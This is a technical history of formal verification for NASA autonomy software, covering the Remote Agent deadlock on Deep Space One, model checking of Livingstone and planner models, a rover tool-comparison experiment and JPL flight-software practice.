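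| Step | What happens | Counter 1 | Counter 2 |
|---:|---|---:|---:|
| 1 | The first thread compares its copy with counter 1. Both are 4, so it will go to sleep next. | 4 | 4 |
| 2 | The computer switches to the second thread, which signals event 1. No thread is asleep, so the signal wakes nothing. | 5 | 4 |
| 3 | The second thread compares its copy with counter 2. Both are 4, so it goes to sleep until event 2. | 5 | 4 |
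| 4 | The computer switches back to the first thread, which goes to sleep until event 1. | 5 | 4 |

Event 1 has already happened, and only the second thread can signal it again. That thread is waiting for event 2, which only the first thread can signal. The counter shows that an event has arrived, but the first thread won't check the counter again until something wakes it.

Any other timing of the signal would have been harmless. If the second thread had signalled before step 1, the first would have found 5 instead of 4 and carried on. If it had signalled after the first thread was asleep, the signal would have woken that thread. The gap was only a few instructions long, so the program could run thousands of times without trouble.

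The repair is to put the comparison and the start of the wait inside a critical section, a stretch of code during which the computer may not switch to another thread that could interfere. The signal then comes either before the comparison or after the thread is asleep, and both cases are safe. The thread must leave the critical section as it falls asleep, or the other thread could never send its signal. The two tasks sharing a camera needed the same kind of repair, because they too could go wrong if interrupted between checking a value and acting on it.

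The daemon had this fault in 1997. It compared the lock table with the database, found them consistent, and then found the event counters unchanged. If a condition failed after these checks but before the daemon went to sleep, the daemon missed the signal and did not interrupt the tasks that relied on the condition. The researchers recommended a critical section then as well. The daemon's missed signal broke the second property but did not cause a deadlock, because the spacecraft had sent the signal and was not waiting for a reply.

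### The weekend search

Researchers in Ames's software engineering group heard on the Tuesday that something had gone wrong and offered to help. On Friday morning the Remote Agent team gave them the executive's source code without saying where the error was, and invited them to see how long formal methods would take to find it. The group decided to finish by Monday, when the flight team would be back from JPL. It called the exercise a "clean room" experiment because its members had no contact that week with anyone who knew the answer.

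The group split into a front-end team and a back-end team. On Friday afternoon the front-end team began reading the code and picked out about 700 suspicious lines, though it wasn't sure they contained the error. On Saturday afternoon it gave those lines to the back-end team and explained how the code was organised, but not where it thought the bug was. The back-end team spent most of its time understanding the code, then wrote a small model of it in Java. On Sunday morning Java PathFinder and Spin found a deadlock in the model, the same one that had occurred in space five days earlier.

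The result came quickly, but the researchers had advantages they would not have had before the flight. They knew that the executive contained an error and that it involved "handshaking", an exchange of signals, between a planner process and an executive process. People had also narrowed down the code by reading it before they used the model checker. Members of both teams noticed that the suspicious lines resembled the daemon's error from 1997, which Havelund and colleagues say helped greatly in narrowing the search.

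The model checker therefore confirmed what the front-end team already suspected. This was still useful because the checker produced an exact sequence of steps leading to the deadlock. But the weekend's work can't be used to estimate how likely a model checker would have been to find the fault in the whole executive, with no failure to start from.

The weekend is also a misleading guide to how much work model checking takes. Simplifying the code took about two hours, compared with 12 person-weeks in 1997, but only because the researchers already knew which small piece they wanted to check. They still had to translate the Lisp into Java by hand, although Java PathFinder was meant to make hand translation unnecessary.

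The group also had to limit the event counters, which go up by one at every event and would give a faithful model an unlimited number of states. It made each counter run 0, 1, 2 and then back to 0, without having proved that this was harmless. If three events arrived between two comparisons, the counter would return to its starting value and the thread would find no change.

The group later built a tool that replaced the counters with statements that are either true or false, such as "the thread's copy equals the event's counter". An automatic prover worked out how each line of the program could change these statements. Where the answer was uncertain, the tool allowed both possibilities, so the simplified program could still do everything the original could. A person still had to choose the statements, and a poor choice produced a model too crude to check the property of interest.

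### Why the earlier study did not prevent the failure

In the slides for a talk, *Model Checking for Autonomy Software*, Pecheur asked whether verification could have found the bug, and answered that it had found it "two years ago". This overstates the result, because the 1997 study found the same mistake in different code. Programmers wrote the code that failed in space only after the study had ended. The researchers' aim was to evaluate model checking, and they had neither the assignment nor the staff to check the whole executive.

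The 1997 result might have helped even without more model checking, because anyone who knew the pattern could have looked for it in the new code, as the front-end team did in 1999. The developer of ESL had received the researchers' error reports, and they presented the study at the *SPIN98 Workshop* in November 1998, six months before the flight.

That developer, Ron Garret (then called Erann Gat), later gave another explanation in *LISP in Space*, an interview on the CoRecursive podcast. He says the team had a formal proof that programs written in ESL could not deadlock, provided programmers used only ESL's own constructs. A colleague who couldn't get the behaviour he needed from those constructs called a lower-level Lisp function instead, so the guarantee no longer applied. Garret blames himself for not telling his colleague about the restriction.

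The story is plausible, because the published version of the faulty code reads the event counter using a double colon, which in Lisp gives access to names that a package has not made public. But Garret describes his memory of the details as "fairly fuzzy", and some of what he recalls does not match other accounts. He says the team revived the executive by sending it the missing event and the run then continued, whereas the flight team reported ending the run and flying a new one on Friday. He also remembers radio signals taking an hour to go out and back. *Formal analysis of a space-craft controller using SPIN* (Havelund, 2001) gives the spacecraft's distance as 96 million kilometres, which makes the round trip about 11 minutes. If the proof he remembers was the 1997 study, it was a search of a simplified model, and it found errors in ESL itself.

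Whatever the exact history, a guarantee about ESL could cover only programs that used it as intended. The team would have needed a way to enforce this, such as a tool that rejected any code calling the lower-level functions.

In 1997 the programmers could only give their opinion that testing would have missed such errors. Two years later, during the flight, an error of the same form stopped the executive after getting through thousands of test runs. This one case is enough to establish that model checking can find faults that matter in practice and that a serious test campaign misses.

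This case doesn't establish how often model checking finds such errors, or whether it was the best use of the time. Nobody gave a second team 12 person-weeks to read the same 3,000 lines, or to run tests that deliberately varied the timing of the threads. Reading the code was quite effective in 1999, when people found the suspicious section in an afternoon or so, though they had the 1997 result to guide them. Nobody knows how many errors the 1997 model left out. The people who judged the method a success were also developing it, although in this case the programmers and the flight team agreed with them.

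After the failure, Bernard and colleagues on the flight team recommended using formal methods to check the reasoning engines thoroughly, especially concurrent ones such as the executive. This would be expensive, but several missions could share the cost because an engine stays the same from one mission to the next while the models change. The 1997 study took about 13 person-weeks, a small part of a project that cost $8 million in all.

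The argument depends on the engines staying the same, but by the time the report appeared, programmers had redesigned the planner and Livingstone and rewritten them in C++. They expected to do the same for the executive, in C, by the end of 2000. Anyone who had verified the Lisp versions would have had to verify the new ones too.

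## Model checking the planner and the fault-diagnosis models

The executive was a conventional concurrent program, and researchers had to model part of it by hand. The planner and Livingstone, the Remote Agent's diagnosis software, depended far more on models of the spacecraft. These models were declarative, meaning that they listed facts, such as that nothing flows through a closed valve, from which each program's reasoning engine drew conclusions. Researchers at Ames decided to check the models and assume that the engines worked correctly.

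In *From Livingstone to SMV*, Pecheur and Simmons compared trusting the engine to the way C programmers trust their compiler. Like the flight team, they expected the engine to change little between missions, so its designers could verify it once for everyone. Pecheur thought theorem proving was the right method for that, though errors were most likely in the model.

### Translating Livingstone's models

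A valve in a Livingstone model has four modes: open, closed, stuck open and stuck closed. In the closed mode, the flow is "off". A command to open takes the valve to the open mode, unless the valve fails and enters one of the stuck modes. The flow can only be off, low, nominal or high, so the model has a finite number of states.

SMV, a symbolic model checker from Carnegie Mellon, reads models of almost the same form. Pecheur and Simmons could therefore write a program, about 4,000 lines long, that translated one into the other without any human abstraction. The hardest part was matching the names of the variables. Users wrote the properties they wanted to check in Livingstone's own style:

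```
(always (globally (implies (not (broken))
    (exists (eventually (high (flow valve-1)))))))
```

The translator turned this into SMV's notation:

```
AG ((!broken) -> EF (ispp.inlet.valve-1.flow = high))
```

`AG` means "in every state of every possible run", and `EF` means "at least one run from here reaches a state where". The property is that whenever nothing is broken, a high flow through valve 1 must be possible, even if it never occurs.

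The translator also came with ready-made checks for mistakes that are easy to make in a declarative model. For example, it could check that exactly one of the conditions for leaving or staying in a mode holds at each step. If two hold, the component has to enter two modes at once, which is a contradiction. If none holds, the model doesn't specify what happens next. When a check failed, SMV produced a sequence of states leading to the violation, which a later version of the translator converted back into Livingstone's terms. The user still had to work out which detail of those states caused the violation.

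The most extensive trial was at Kennedy Space Center, on the model of a plant for making rocket propellant from the Martian atmosphere. In 2000 the model had about $10^{50}$ states, and SMV could process it in less than a minute. *Symbolic Model Checking of Domain Models for Autonomous Spacecrafts* (Pecheur, 2001) reports that it had grown to $7.16 \times 10^{55}$ reachable states by November 2001. Standard SMV ran out of memory on this version, but a modified SMV took 29 seconds to check that all 163 component modes were reachable. A later overview, *Verification of Intelligent Control Software* (Pecheur), gives the time of under a minute for a model with $10^{17}$ states, probably an earlier version.

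The errors it found were less impressive than the state counts. Pecheur and Simmons report in their slides that the work on the plant exposed a mistake in how the model represented flow. In Deep Space One's models, the translator helped find several minor bugs that extensive conventional testing had missed. The translator was supposed to spare engineers from learning SMV, but the developer who ran the trial at Kennedy faced what Pecheur called "a steep learning curve".

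### Why so many states were manageable

A model checker that visited a billion states a second would need about $2 \times 10^{39}$ years for the propellant plant. SMV avoids this by working with whole sets of states. If $R_0$ is the set of starting states, it repeatedly computes

$$R_{i+1} = R_i \cup \{\text{states reachable in one step from } R_i\}$$

and stops when the set no longer grows. Every state of the plant model was at most three transitions from the start, so $R_3$ already contained all of them, and one more round was enough to confirm it. The number of rounds depends on how deep the state space is, however many states there are at each level.

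The amount of computation in each round depends on how compactly SMV can describe the set. For example, 100 valves that can each be in any of four modes, regardless of the others, have $4^{100}$, or about $10^{60}$, combined states, but "each valve can be in any mode" describes them all. SMV stores such descriptions as binary decision diagrams, which are graphs of yes-or-no questions about the variables, with identical parts merged. Sets with many irregular exceptions need large diagrams, and in the worst case the diagrams grow exponentially with the size of the system.

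Livingstone's models tend to have few such exceptions. They describe passive parts such as tanks and sensors, which respond to commands but rarely require events to happen in a particular order. Almost any command can come next, and any component may fail at any moment, so the state space is very broad and very shallow. Searching these models for deadlocks, the fault that stopped the executive, is pointless because some component can always fail, so there is always a possible next step.

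Many variables in these models depend entirely on others, as the flow through a closed valve does. The modified SMV also replaced each of these dependent variables with its definition, which removed 209 of the 588 yes-or-no variables in the plant's diagrams.

### Planner models

Researchers at Ames had tried model checking on planner models before they built the translator. They translated a small model of a robot, written in the language of the Remote Agent's planner, by hand for three model checkers. Pecheur reports that SMV took 0.05 seconds, while Spin and Murphi, a checker from Stanford, each took about 30 seconds. Spin and Murphi had to list every state separately and imitate the declarative constraints with a large loop. The checks found several flaws that testing had missed. But the researchers checked only one small model and left out all its timing information, which matters a great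 deal in a schedule.

JPL later used Spin to check the models for another planner, ASPEN, which ran on the Earth Observing-1 satellite. In *Automated Testing of Planning Models*, Havelund, Groce and colleagues explain the method with an invented rover that drills, sends results to an orbiting spacecraft and recharges its battery. They used Spin to check the claim that no sequence of activities ends with the rover sending data. Any counterexample is a plan for sending data, so Spin in effect acts as a planner.

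The first plan Spin found had the rover sending data before it had drilled, because the model did not require the data buffer to be full. This error would have let the planner produce a useless plan. After that condition was added, Spin found no plan, which revealed a second error that would have stopped the planner from producing any. The battery started with 75 units of power and gained 25 from charging, while drilling used 70 and sending used 30. That left $75 + 25 - 70 - 30 = 0$, but the model required a reserve of 10. With a starting charge of 85 and a larger battery, Spin found a sensible plan, and a further check showed that no plan could send data without drilling first.

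The real satellite's model had more than 100 kinds of activity and about 7,300 lines. Its designers worried that two imaging instruments might use the same data recorder at once. The usual way to test such a model was to generate around 100 plans and read them. Spin explored 2.5 billion states and found no such conflict. The search took 2.6 days on one processor or eight hours on eight processors.

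This was far more than anyone could read, but it was not a proof. *Model Checking Artificial Intelligence Based Planners* (Smith, Holzmann and colleagues, 2005) had presented the method as a guarantee about the possible plans, but on the satellite's model Spin did not cover the whole state space. To save memory, it kept a compressed record of the states it had visited, so it could mistake a new state for an old one and skip it. Havelund and colleagues claim to have shown "with high probability" that there are no unsafe plans, but they don't estimate how much of the state space they missed, so it is hard to know what probability they mean. The translation also left out durations and priorities.

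With any planner, engineers have to trade flexibility against ease of verification. A tightly constrained model allows fewer plans, so they can check it more completely, but it leaves the spacecraft less able to respond to surprises.

### Where a correct model falls short

An autonomous system can fail even when its model is correct and its engine is sound. Planning and diagnosis problems can take impractically long to solve completely, so engines use shortcuts. ASPEN searches only a small part of the possible plans, so it may find none even when a good one exists. Livingstone limits how many explanations it considers so that it can answer in time.

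The sensors may also provide too little information. A closed valve and one that is stuck closed look the same until someone tries to open them. Nelson and Pecheur therefore listed "diagnosability", whether the available readings are enough to identify a fault, separately from the correctness of the model and the engine. If the readings are not enough, the spacecraft may need another sensor rather than a change to its software.

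Model checking can test for this. Engineers give two copies of the model the same commands and search for a pair of runs with identical readings in which only one copy has the fault. If such a pair exists, no diagnosis program could tell from those readings whether the fault is present. Pecheur worked on this method with Alessandro Cimatti and Roberto Cavada of the Italian research institute IRST, and later reported that a model checker could analyse large models of space vehicles in seconds.

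Pecheur concluded that model checking could not handle complete applications that combined the engine and the model. For the propellant plant, he estimated that the program issuing commands would have 10 to 100 states and the simulated plant $10^{55}$. Livingstone remembers past states, so a history of $n$ steps would multiply the total by another $10^{55n}$. With two steps of history, the product is at least $10^{1 + 55 + 110} = 10^{166}$. Writing a model of the engine and its data structures would also be slow and prone to error.

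### Running the real engine through many scenarios

As a substitute, Ames built Livingstone PathFinder, which ran the actual diagnosis program against a simulated device. Lindsey and Pecheur, in *Simulation-Based Verification of Autonomous Controllers via Livingstone PathFinder*, describe it as a combination of testing and model checking. An engineer writes a script of possible commands and faults. For example, three commands in a fixed order, with one of three faults occurring before, between or after them, give $4 \times 3 = 12$ runs. The tool saves the program's state at each step, so it can go back and try a different branch without starting again. After every step, it compares Livingstone's diagnosis with the faults it injected into the simulator.

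They tried it on a model of the propulsion system of the X-34, an experimental space vehicle. One script, based on the development team's own tests, covered 89 states. Another covered 10,216 in a little over three hours. The model had around $10^{55}$ states, so even the longer script covered only a minute fraction of them.

Deciding what counted as an error was difficult. Livingstone produces a list of possible explanations. When the tool required one of them to match the true state exactly, it reported 9,621 errors on the longer script, only 137 of them nontrivial. Most came from faults with no visible effect yet, such as a stuck valve that nobody had tried to move. A looser test, which required only that at least one explanation contain no false faults, reported five errors, all worth investigating.

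However, the looser test could detect only faults that Livingstone reported wrongly, not faults it missed. A diagnosis of "nothing is wrong" contains no false faults, so the test always accepted it, even when Livingstone had missed something dangerous. To find missed faults, engineers had to go back to the long list.

In one of the five cases, a valve supplying helium to a propellant tank stuck open after a command to close it. Livingstone's explanations included a faulty position sensor but not the stuck valve. Specialists fixed this by adjusting the fault probabilities in the model. The wider search found this error, but the development team's own scenarios produced none under the same test.

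Another error was in the Livingstone engine, which did not restore its internal data properly when it returned to a saved state, and then gave wrong diagnoses. The tool relied heavily on returning to saved states, and the bug might never have mattered in flight. But it shows that the engine needed checking too.

In these experiments, PathFinder's simulator used the same model as the diagnosis program, so if the model was wrong about the real propulsion system, both would be wrong in the same way and PathFinder could miss the error. Lindsey and Pecheur knew this and were working on connecting an independent simulator from Johnson Space Center. By then, only PathFinder's developers had used the tool.

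### What happened to Livingstone

A second version of Livingstone flew in 2004 as an experiment on Earth Observing-1. Most of the vehicles NASA had planned to use it on either never flew or left the agency. NASA cancelled the X-34 in 2001, handed the X-37 spaceplane to the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, in 2004, and never built the shuttle successor for which Nelson and Pecheur had prepared their tools. Those decisions concerned whole vehicles, so they are weak evidence about whether anyone could have verified the diagnosis software.

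Livingstone's engine kept changing, which counts against the idea of verifying it once and for all. The C++ version added tracking of the device's state over time, and by 2004 programmers were developing a third generation to handle continuous quantities as well as discrete ones.

### Checking one plan instead of the planner

A much simpler idea from the same period has lasted better. During tests of the Remote Agent, researchers at JPL loaded logs of its messages into a database and wrote the spacecraft's flight rules as queries. Pecheur reports that each query took about two minutes on some 60 execution traces, and that all the traces obeyed the rules. The result applied only to those runs, but the logs came from the whole Remote Agent, which no model checker could handle, and the method took much less work to set up than model checking.

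Martin Feather and Ben Smith checked the planner's output by automatically turning each finished plan into rows of a database and the planner's constraints into queries. Menzies and Pecheur recommended this approach for any program that takes declarative constraints and produces a declarative result, because engineers can build the checker once and use it on any number of plans.

Planning researchers came to rely on independent plan checkers. The best known is VAL, by Richard Howey, Derek Long and Maria Fox, which the International Planning Competition has used to check entrants' plans. Given a plan and a problem written in PDDL, the field's standard language, VAL steps through the plan and checks whether each action is allowed when it occurs and whether the goal holds at the end.

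Checking a single plan takes far less work than verifying the planner. There are $100^{20} = 10^{40}$ possible sequences of 20 actions chosen from 100, and verifying the planner means showing that it will never produce an unacceptable one, whatever goal and starting conditions it receives. Checking a plan means working through only its 20 actions. The checker also doesn't depend on how the planner works, so engineers can replace the planner without verifying the new one. Rushby had proposed the same kind of check in 1988 for plans to load transport aircraft.

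Such a check can also run on board. In *Formal Approach for the Verification of Onboard Autonomous Functions in Observation Satellites*, Mussot, Dal Zilio and colleagues (2020) describe a "telecommand verifier" that decides whether a sequence of instructions is safe before the satellite carries it out. They treat the verifier itself as safety-critical software, which is necessary because a fault in it could let a dangerous sequence through.

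Checking plans one at a time gives up any guarantee that the planner will replace a rejected plan in time. A satellite photographing the Earth can usually wait for help from the ground, but a probe braking into orbit behind a planet can't. A valid plan can also fail in execution, as the Remote Agent's did when its executive deadlocked.

These checkers have become more useful now that language models write plans. Livingstone was manageable because it had a separate declarative model that engineers could translate into SMV. A language model has no such separate model, but VAL can check a plan from any source, and by 2025 researchers were using it to score plans from language models. JPL's engineers also checked AI-planned drives for the Perseverance rover before sending them to Mars.

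VAL checks a plan against a PDDL description of the problem, so the check is only as good as that description. If engineers write the PDDL, they can inspect and reuse it, much as they did with Livingstone's models. If a language model translates an English request into PDDL and then plans from that translation, the translation may omit a condition the user cared about, and VAL will accept a plan that violates that condition.

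## Experiments comparing verification tools, and whether engineers adopted them

Researchers at Ames compared model checking with other methods on the control software of a prototype Mars rover. Nobody had done this with the earlier Remote Agent. Brat, Giannakopoulou and colleagues report the comparison in *Experimental Evaluation of Verification and Validation Tools on Martian Rover Software* (2004).

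### Four pairs and one rover program

The program was the executive of K9, an experimental rover at Ames. Like the Remote Agent's executive, it carried out plans by running several threads at once. It had about 35,000 lines of C++, including a 9,600-line core. The tools could not read C++, so the researchers translated the core by hand, with some simplifications, into 7,300 lines of Java and a shorter version in C.

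They then put real bugs from the developers' change log back into the Java version. They started with 12, used one for training, and found another that the code could never reach. The remaining ten were four deadlocks, five errors in carrying out plans, and one data race, in which two threads use the same variable at once and at least one of them changes it.

Eight people worked in pairs, and each pair used one method. After three days of training, each person had 48 hours, 16 for each of three successive versions of the program. The testers were two Ames engineers with long experience of development and testing. The model-checking pair were doctoral students on summer internships, one of whom had helped develop their tool, Java PathFinder.

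Another pair used runtime analysis, which uses one run of a program to find errors that could occur in other runs. Suppose one thread takes lock A and then lock B, while another takes B and then A. Most runs will finish, but if each thread takes its first lock before either takes its second, they will wait for each other forever. The pair's main tool, JPaX, records an arrow from A to B whenever a thread takes B while holding A, and warns if the arrows form a loop. It can therefore detect a possible deadlock in a run that did not deadlock. To find data races, it checks whether every thread that uses a shared variable holds the same lock when using it.

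The last pair used static analysis, which examines source code without running it. Their tool, PolySpace Verifier, marked an operation green if it could never cause a run-time error such as dividing by zero, and red if it always would. Orange meant that the operation might cause an error, or that the tool could not tell.

### What each pair found

Brat and colleagues describe three of the four deadlocks individually. The table shows how the pairs working on the Java code did on these and on the other seeded errors.

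| Seeded error | Testing | Runtime analysis | Model checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple deadlock | Found | Found | Found |
| Subtler deadlock | Missed | Found | Found |
| Most complex deadlock | Missed | Missed | Found |
| Data race | Missed | Found in every version | Found in the last version |
| Five plan errors | Fewest found | Most found | In between |

JPaX gave no false alarms and needed almost no preparation. It missed the most complex deadlock because its diagram recorded only locks, and the threads in that deadlock were waiting for signals. The deadlock that stopped the Remote Agent in space was also of this type, so JPaX's deadlock check would probably have missed it. Its check for data races could still have helped. Havelund and Visser report in *Program Model Checking as a New Trend* that they found the Remote Agent deadlock in a Java translation of the code by first looking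 for data races and then model checking the threads involved.

The model-checking pair lost hours because the researchers had given them a simplified version of the program's clock that could return any time. Java PathFinder soon reported an error, which the pair eventually dismissed as a false alarm. The error was real, although the sequence of steps the tool had reported could not happen. The pair then wrote a more realistic clock, which produced fewer false alarms but could hide real errors. A mistake in the researchers' test-plan generator also kept the pair from finding one plan error until the last version.

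The static-analysis pair worked on different code with different errors, so their score isn't comparable with the others'. Their long runs usually took eight hours, and one took 23. PolySpace produced so many orange warnings that the pair overlooked some obvious errors and reported many false ones. Sorting through the warnings also made them read the code closely, and they found four mistakes in the program's logic that PolySpace was not designed to detect.

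### How much the comparison can support

The pairs also reported 18 previously unknown errors, including three deadlocks, though some may have been the same error in different forms. Testing and runtime analysis found many of these. Model checking found two, each of which another pair also found. The testers found two new deadlocks late in the experiment by changing the threads' priorities and inserting delays. The researchers left all 18 errors out of the comparison because they could not classify them reliably, although counting them might well have changed the ranking.

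Only one pair used each method, so the experiment also can't separate the effect of the method from the effect of the people using it. One member of the runtime-analysis pair was particularly good at finding errors by reading code. That pair found the most plan errors, but often in the same way as the testers, by printing what the rover did and comparing it with the plan, so this result is weak evidence about their tools. Several of the researchers had also developed tools used in the experiment, and they said clearly that their results could not be generalised.

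The evidence on concurrency is stronger because it agrees with the Remote Agent case. Two capable testers missed timing errors that the tools found, some of them within a day. For other kinds of error, the experiment gives little reason to prefer model checking to testing. A larger study would have required a lot of labor, since even this one took at least a person-year to prepare, run and interpret.

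### Java PathFinder after 1999

Havelund and Visser thought the first Java PathFinder, which translated Java into Spin's language, was suitable for programs of up to about 2,000 lines. It confirmed a suspected deadlock in a 1,400-line game server, but it could not translate decimal numbers, functions that call themselves, or Java's standard library, which most programs use. As the translator came to cover more of the language, each new feature became harder to add.

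Willem Visser and others at Ames therefore wrote a new version with its own Java virtual machine, the program that runs Java's compiled code. It could run every instruction in that code, stop at any point, and return to an earlier state to try a different order of events. It still could not follow calls to code outside Java, such as those to read a file or use a network, unless someone described what those calls did.

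The main difficulty was memory, because each state of a Java program includes all its threads and objects. *Model Checking Programs* (Visser, Havelund and colleagues, 2002) reports that an early version used up 512 megabytes after about 50,000 states, or roughly 10 kilobytes per state, and examined only about 20 states a second. Because one step of a program usually changes very little of its state, the developers stored each distinct part of a state once, in a table, and represented a whole state as a list of positions in the tables. The new version could store millions of states in the same memory and examine 500 to 1,500 a second, though Spin was still at least ten times faster.

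An exhaustive search for the Remote Agent's deadlock ran out of memory. The developers then added a search that first tried the states with the most blocked threads, and it found the deadlock within seconds. This made the tool better at finding faults, but a search that looks only where faults are likely can't rule out faults elsewhere.

Visser and colleagues hoped that formal methods would become part of the work of "everyday software developers", who would demand the technology without researchers having to push it. More than 100 organisations registered to use Java PathFinder after its release in February 2001. According to the slides *Using Java PathFinder for Program Understanding and Defect Visualization* (2010), its main users at that time were academic researchers, including groups at more than 20 universities. Fujitsu and several other large companies also used it. Within NASA, most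 of its use was at Ames, where it was developed.

The tool's use was limited partly by its language. Java was popular and easier to analyse than C++, but NASA wrote most of its flight software in C. John Penix of Ames listed languages among the obstacles to wider use in his slides, *Practical Model Checking*. The rover experiment had the same problem. The tool was meant to remove the need for translation, but someone still had to translate 7,300 lines by hand.

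### From 30 lines a day to 1,000

Lowry reported that one person could analyse 30 lines of code a day in 1997 and 1,000 in 2002. Two of the Ames projects give a rough check on these figures.

In 1998 the engineering company Honeywell asked Ames to look for an error in DEOS, its operating system for aircraft computers. DEOS was supposed to guarantee each program its share of the processor's time, and testing had missed an error in how it did so. Honeywell knew what the error was but did not tell the researchers. It gave them 1,500 of the system's 10,000 lines of code, and they found the error in three person-months. That is about 25 lines per working day, close to Lowry's earlier figure.

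In the rover experiment, two people had two days for each version of a 7,300-line program, or about 1,800 lines per person per day. But they received the Java translation and the plan generator ready-made. At Honeywell, the researchers had spent a month translating the code and two months building an environment, which simulates everything the program might have to respond to. They later found a way to build the environment in a few days. Lowry's thirtyfold improvement therefore came partly from automation, but the higher figure may also leave out work that someone still had to do.

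The figure also counts lines given to a tool, not the share of a program's behaviour that the tool explores. At 1,000 lines a day, a three-million-line program, about the size of Curiosity's, would take roughly 13 person-years. NASA could afford that, but the number of states grows much faster than the number of lines, so no team could check the whole program at that rate.

Honeywell was impressed enough to set up its own model-checking team, which then checked more complex versions of DEOS and planned to check the applications that ran on it. This is better evidence of adoption than the registrations for Java PathFinder, because Honeywell was paying its own engineers to continue the work.

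### Flight software at JPL

JPL used Spin on important parts of the software for Cassini, Deep Space One and the Mars Exploration Rovers, and nearly always found unexpected defects. Engineers had to update each Spin model as the code changed.

For Deep Impact, which struck a comet in July 2005, a team from the University of Oregon and JPL checked the software that detected faults on the spacecraft and coordinated the responses. In the University of Oregon's *UO Research Protects Space Vessel*, Razermera Mamy explains that the team did not need a separate model because it checked the same state machine that appeared in the code. Still, the calculations for a large application could easily run out of time or memory unless the engineers were skilful. Razermera Mamy does not say how many errors the team found.

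JPL had a strong financial reason to look for better methods. Before the Mars Exploration Rovers landed, NASA estimated that a coding error that shut one down overnight would cost $4.4 million, the rover's $400 million cost divided by its planned 90 days. In January 2004 the rover Spirit stopped communicating after 18 Martian days because of a problem with the files in its flash memory. *Establishing Flight Software Reliability*, by Groce, Havelund and colleagues, describes work at JPL that aimed for more confidence than ordinary testing could give, but under tight deadlines and with limited resources.

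For Curiosity, JPL ran four static analysers on all the flight code every night. Their reports overlapped surprisingly little, so running several was worthwhile. The code also had to follow 31 rules, which JPL chose because breaking them had contributed to problems on earlier missions. One rule required every loop to have a limit that a tool could verify. Tools checked most of the rules automatically.

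The analysers' reports went into the same system as comments from human reviewers, and the programmer responsible for each module had to answer both. In 145 code reviews between 2008 and 2012, programmers dealt with about 30,000 reports from tools and 10,000 comments from colleagues. About 84 per cent of these led to a change in the code, with almost no difference between the two sources. Many of the changes may have been minor rather than fixes for serious faults, but the similar rates show that programmers took the tools' reports as seriously as their colleagues' comments.

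JPL also required assertions, statements in the code that should always be true, and these made up 2.26 per cent of the flight software. On earlier missions JPL had switched them off after testing, but on Curiosity they stayed on. A failed assertion would normally put the spacecraft into a safe state. For the landing, the backup computer had a simpler version of the software so that it would not repeat the main program's mistakes, but it never had to take over.

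Model checking had a smaller role. The flight software ran 120 tasks in parallel, so timing faults were a constant danger, but JPL applied the model checker Spin only to selected critical parts. These included the program that decided which of the two computers took control at start-up, the file system for the flash memory, and the software that managed the rover's data. Engineers worked closely with the designer of the data-management software to reduce its 45,000 lines of C by hand to a 1,600-line model. In most cases Spin found subtle timing faults, which the programmers could fix.

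### Why static analysis spread further

The kind of analyser JPL used checks for a built-in list of mistakes, such as reading a variable before setting it. These are mistakes in almost any program, so the programmer does not have to write a specification. The analyser also does not need a simulated spacecraft, and it can check millions of lines of code overnight.

A model checker can look for deadlocks without a specification too, but checking whether a program does its particular job requires someone to specify that job. Havelund and Visser found that software engineers had trouble stating such requirements even in English, and that translating them into logic was easier. Engineers also have to supply an environment and usually simplify the program. That effort is easiest to justify for a small, critical piece of concurrent code, where testing is weakest.

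The static analysers also succeeded by offering weaker guarantees. PolySpace tried to account for every operation that might fail, so its green marks were guarantees, but it also produced so many orange warnings that they overwhelmed the pair in the rover experiment. JPL chose analysers that reported likely bugs with few false alarms. These tools can be very useful to programmers, even though a clean report does not prove that the code is free of the errors they check for. Static analysis therefore became routine largely as a way of finding faults, and it gave little of the assurance that formal verification was meant to provide.

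### The forecast of "another button"

The rover experiment supports the idea behind Pecheur's forecast of a button beside the debugger, which was that convenience affects whether people use a tool. The runtime-analysis pair had a second tool, DBRover, which checked each run against formulas describing the plan. The researchers asked them to use DBRover as much as possible, but the pair often read the printed output instead because writing the formulas took longer. The pair said they would have used DBRover more if another tool had written the formulas for them, and the researchers later built such a tool.

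JPL came closest to Pecheur's button with a program that extracted a model directly from C code. JPL engineers demonstrated it on a published algorithm for a queue shared by several threads. The algorithm came with a four-page proof, but other researchers spent months trying to check the proof with a theorem prover and discovered that both the proof and the algorithm were wrong. The computer scientist Leslie Lamport later showed that a model checker could find the flaws in less than two days, most of which he spent writing the model. With JPL's extractor, finding them took one command and about 12 seconds. However, the engineers already knew that the algorithm was faulty, and they had first written a small test program and a nine-line configuration file.

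JPL ran the Spin model checker after every change to the code of Curiosity's file system, and it often caught new mistakes surprisingly easily. Pecheur expected this kind of use, but this was one subsystem, at a laboratory where Spin's creator, Gerard Holzmann, worked. Java PathFinder had limited use outside universities, but that does not refute the forecast, because for most developers it was never as easy as pressing a button. NASA even produced a guidebook, *Program Model Checking*, to teach practitioners the method.

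NASA has since built CoCoSim, which comes much closer to meeting Pecheur's condition. It runs model checkers on control-system designs from inside Simulink, the software engineers often use to create them, and replays any error as a simulation. A fair test of the forecast in 2026 would count how many engineers who have such a tool use it regularly. JPL's experience suggests that some would, but the forecast remains unsettled because neither JPL's work on Curiosity nor the 2010 description of Java PathFinder's users can show whether most developers would.

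## Mathematical proofs about systems that keep learning

The group at Asilomar had three ideas for systems that keep learning: verify the system again after every change, prove that learning can never take it out of a safe region, or certify every system with a certain structure at once. Progress on each idea depended largely on what researchers were willing to assume about the plant, the engineers' word for whatever the controller controls.

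### Verifying again after each change

In *Asimovian Adaptive Agents* (2000), Diana Gordon of the US Naval Research Laboratory worked out which kinds of learning require verifying an agent's plan again. The title refers to Isaac Asimov's fictional law that a robot may not harm a human. Each agent follows a plan with a finite number of states, and the agents' actions determine the next transition. In her example, one rover collects samples, a second carries them to a lander, and the lander sends data to Earth. A model checker verifies the plans before the mission, and the agents then learn by altering one transition at a time.

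A plan amounts to the set of action sequences it permits, and a property holds if every sequence in the set satisfies it. Deleting a transition, or narrowing the conditions for taking it, can only remove sequences. The remaining ones still satisfy the property, so no new check is necessary. For example, if the lander's transmitter breaks, the lander can delete "transmit" from its plan without rechecking the properties that held before. However, a plan that permits nothing also satisfies every property, so the learner has to make sure that its plan is still useful.

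Other changes can introduce sequences that nobody has checked. The table gives Gordon's results for a single plan.

| Learning step | "X never happens" | "X is always followed by Y" |
|---|---|---|
| Delete a transition or narrow its conditions | Still holds | Still holds |
| Move a condition to another existing transition from the same state | Still holds | Check again |
| Add a transition or broaden its conditions | Check again | Check again |

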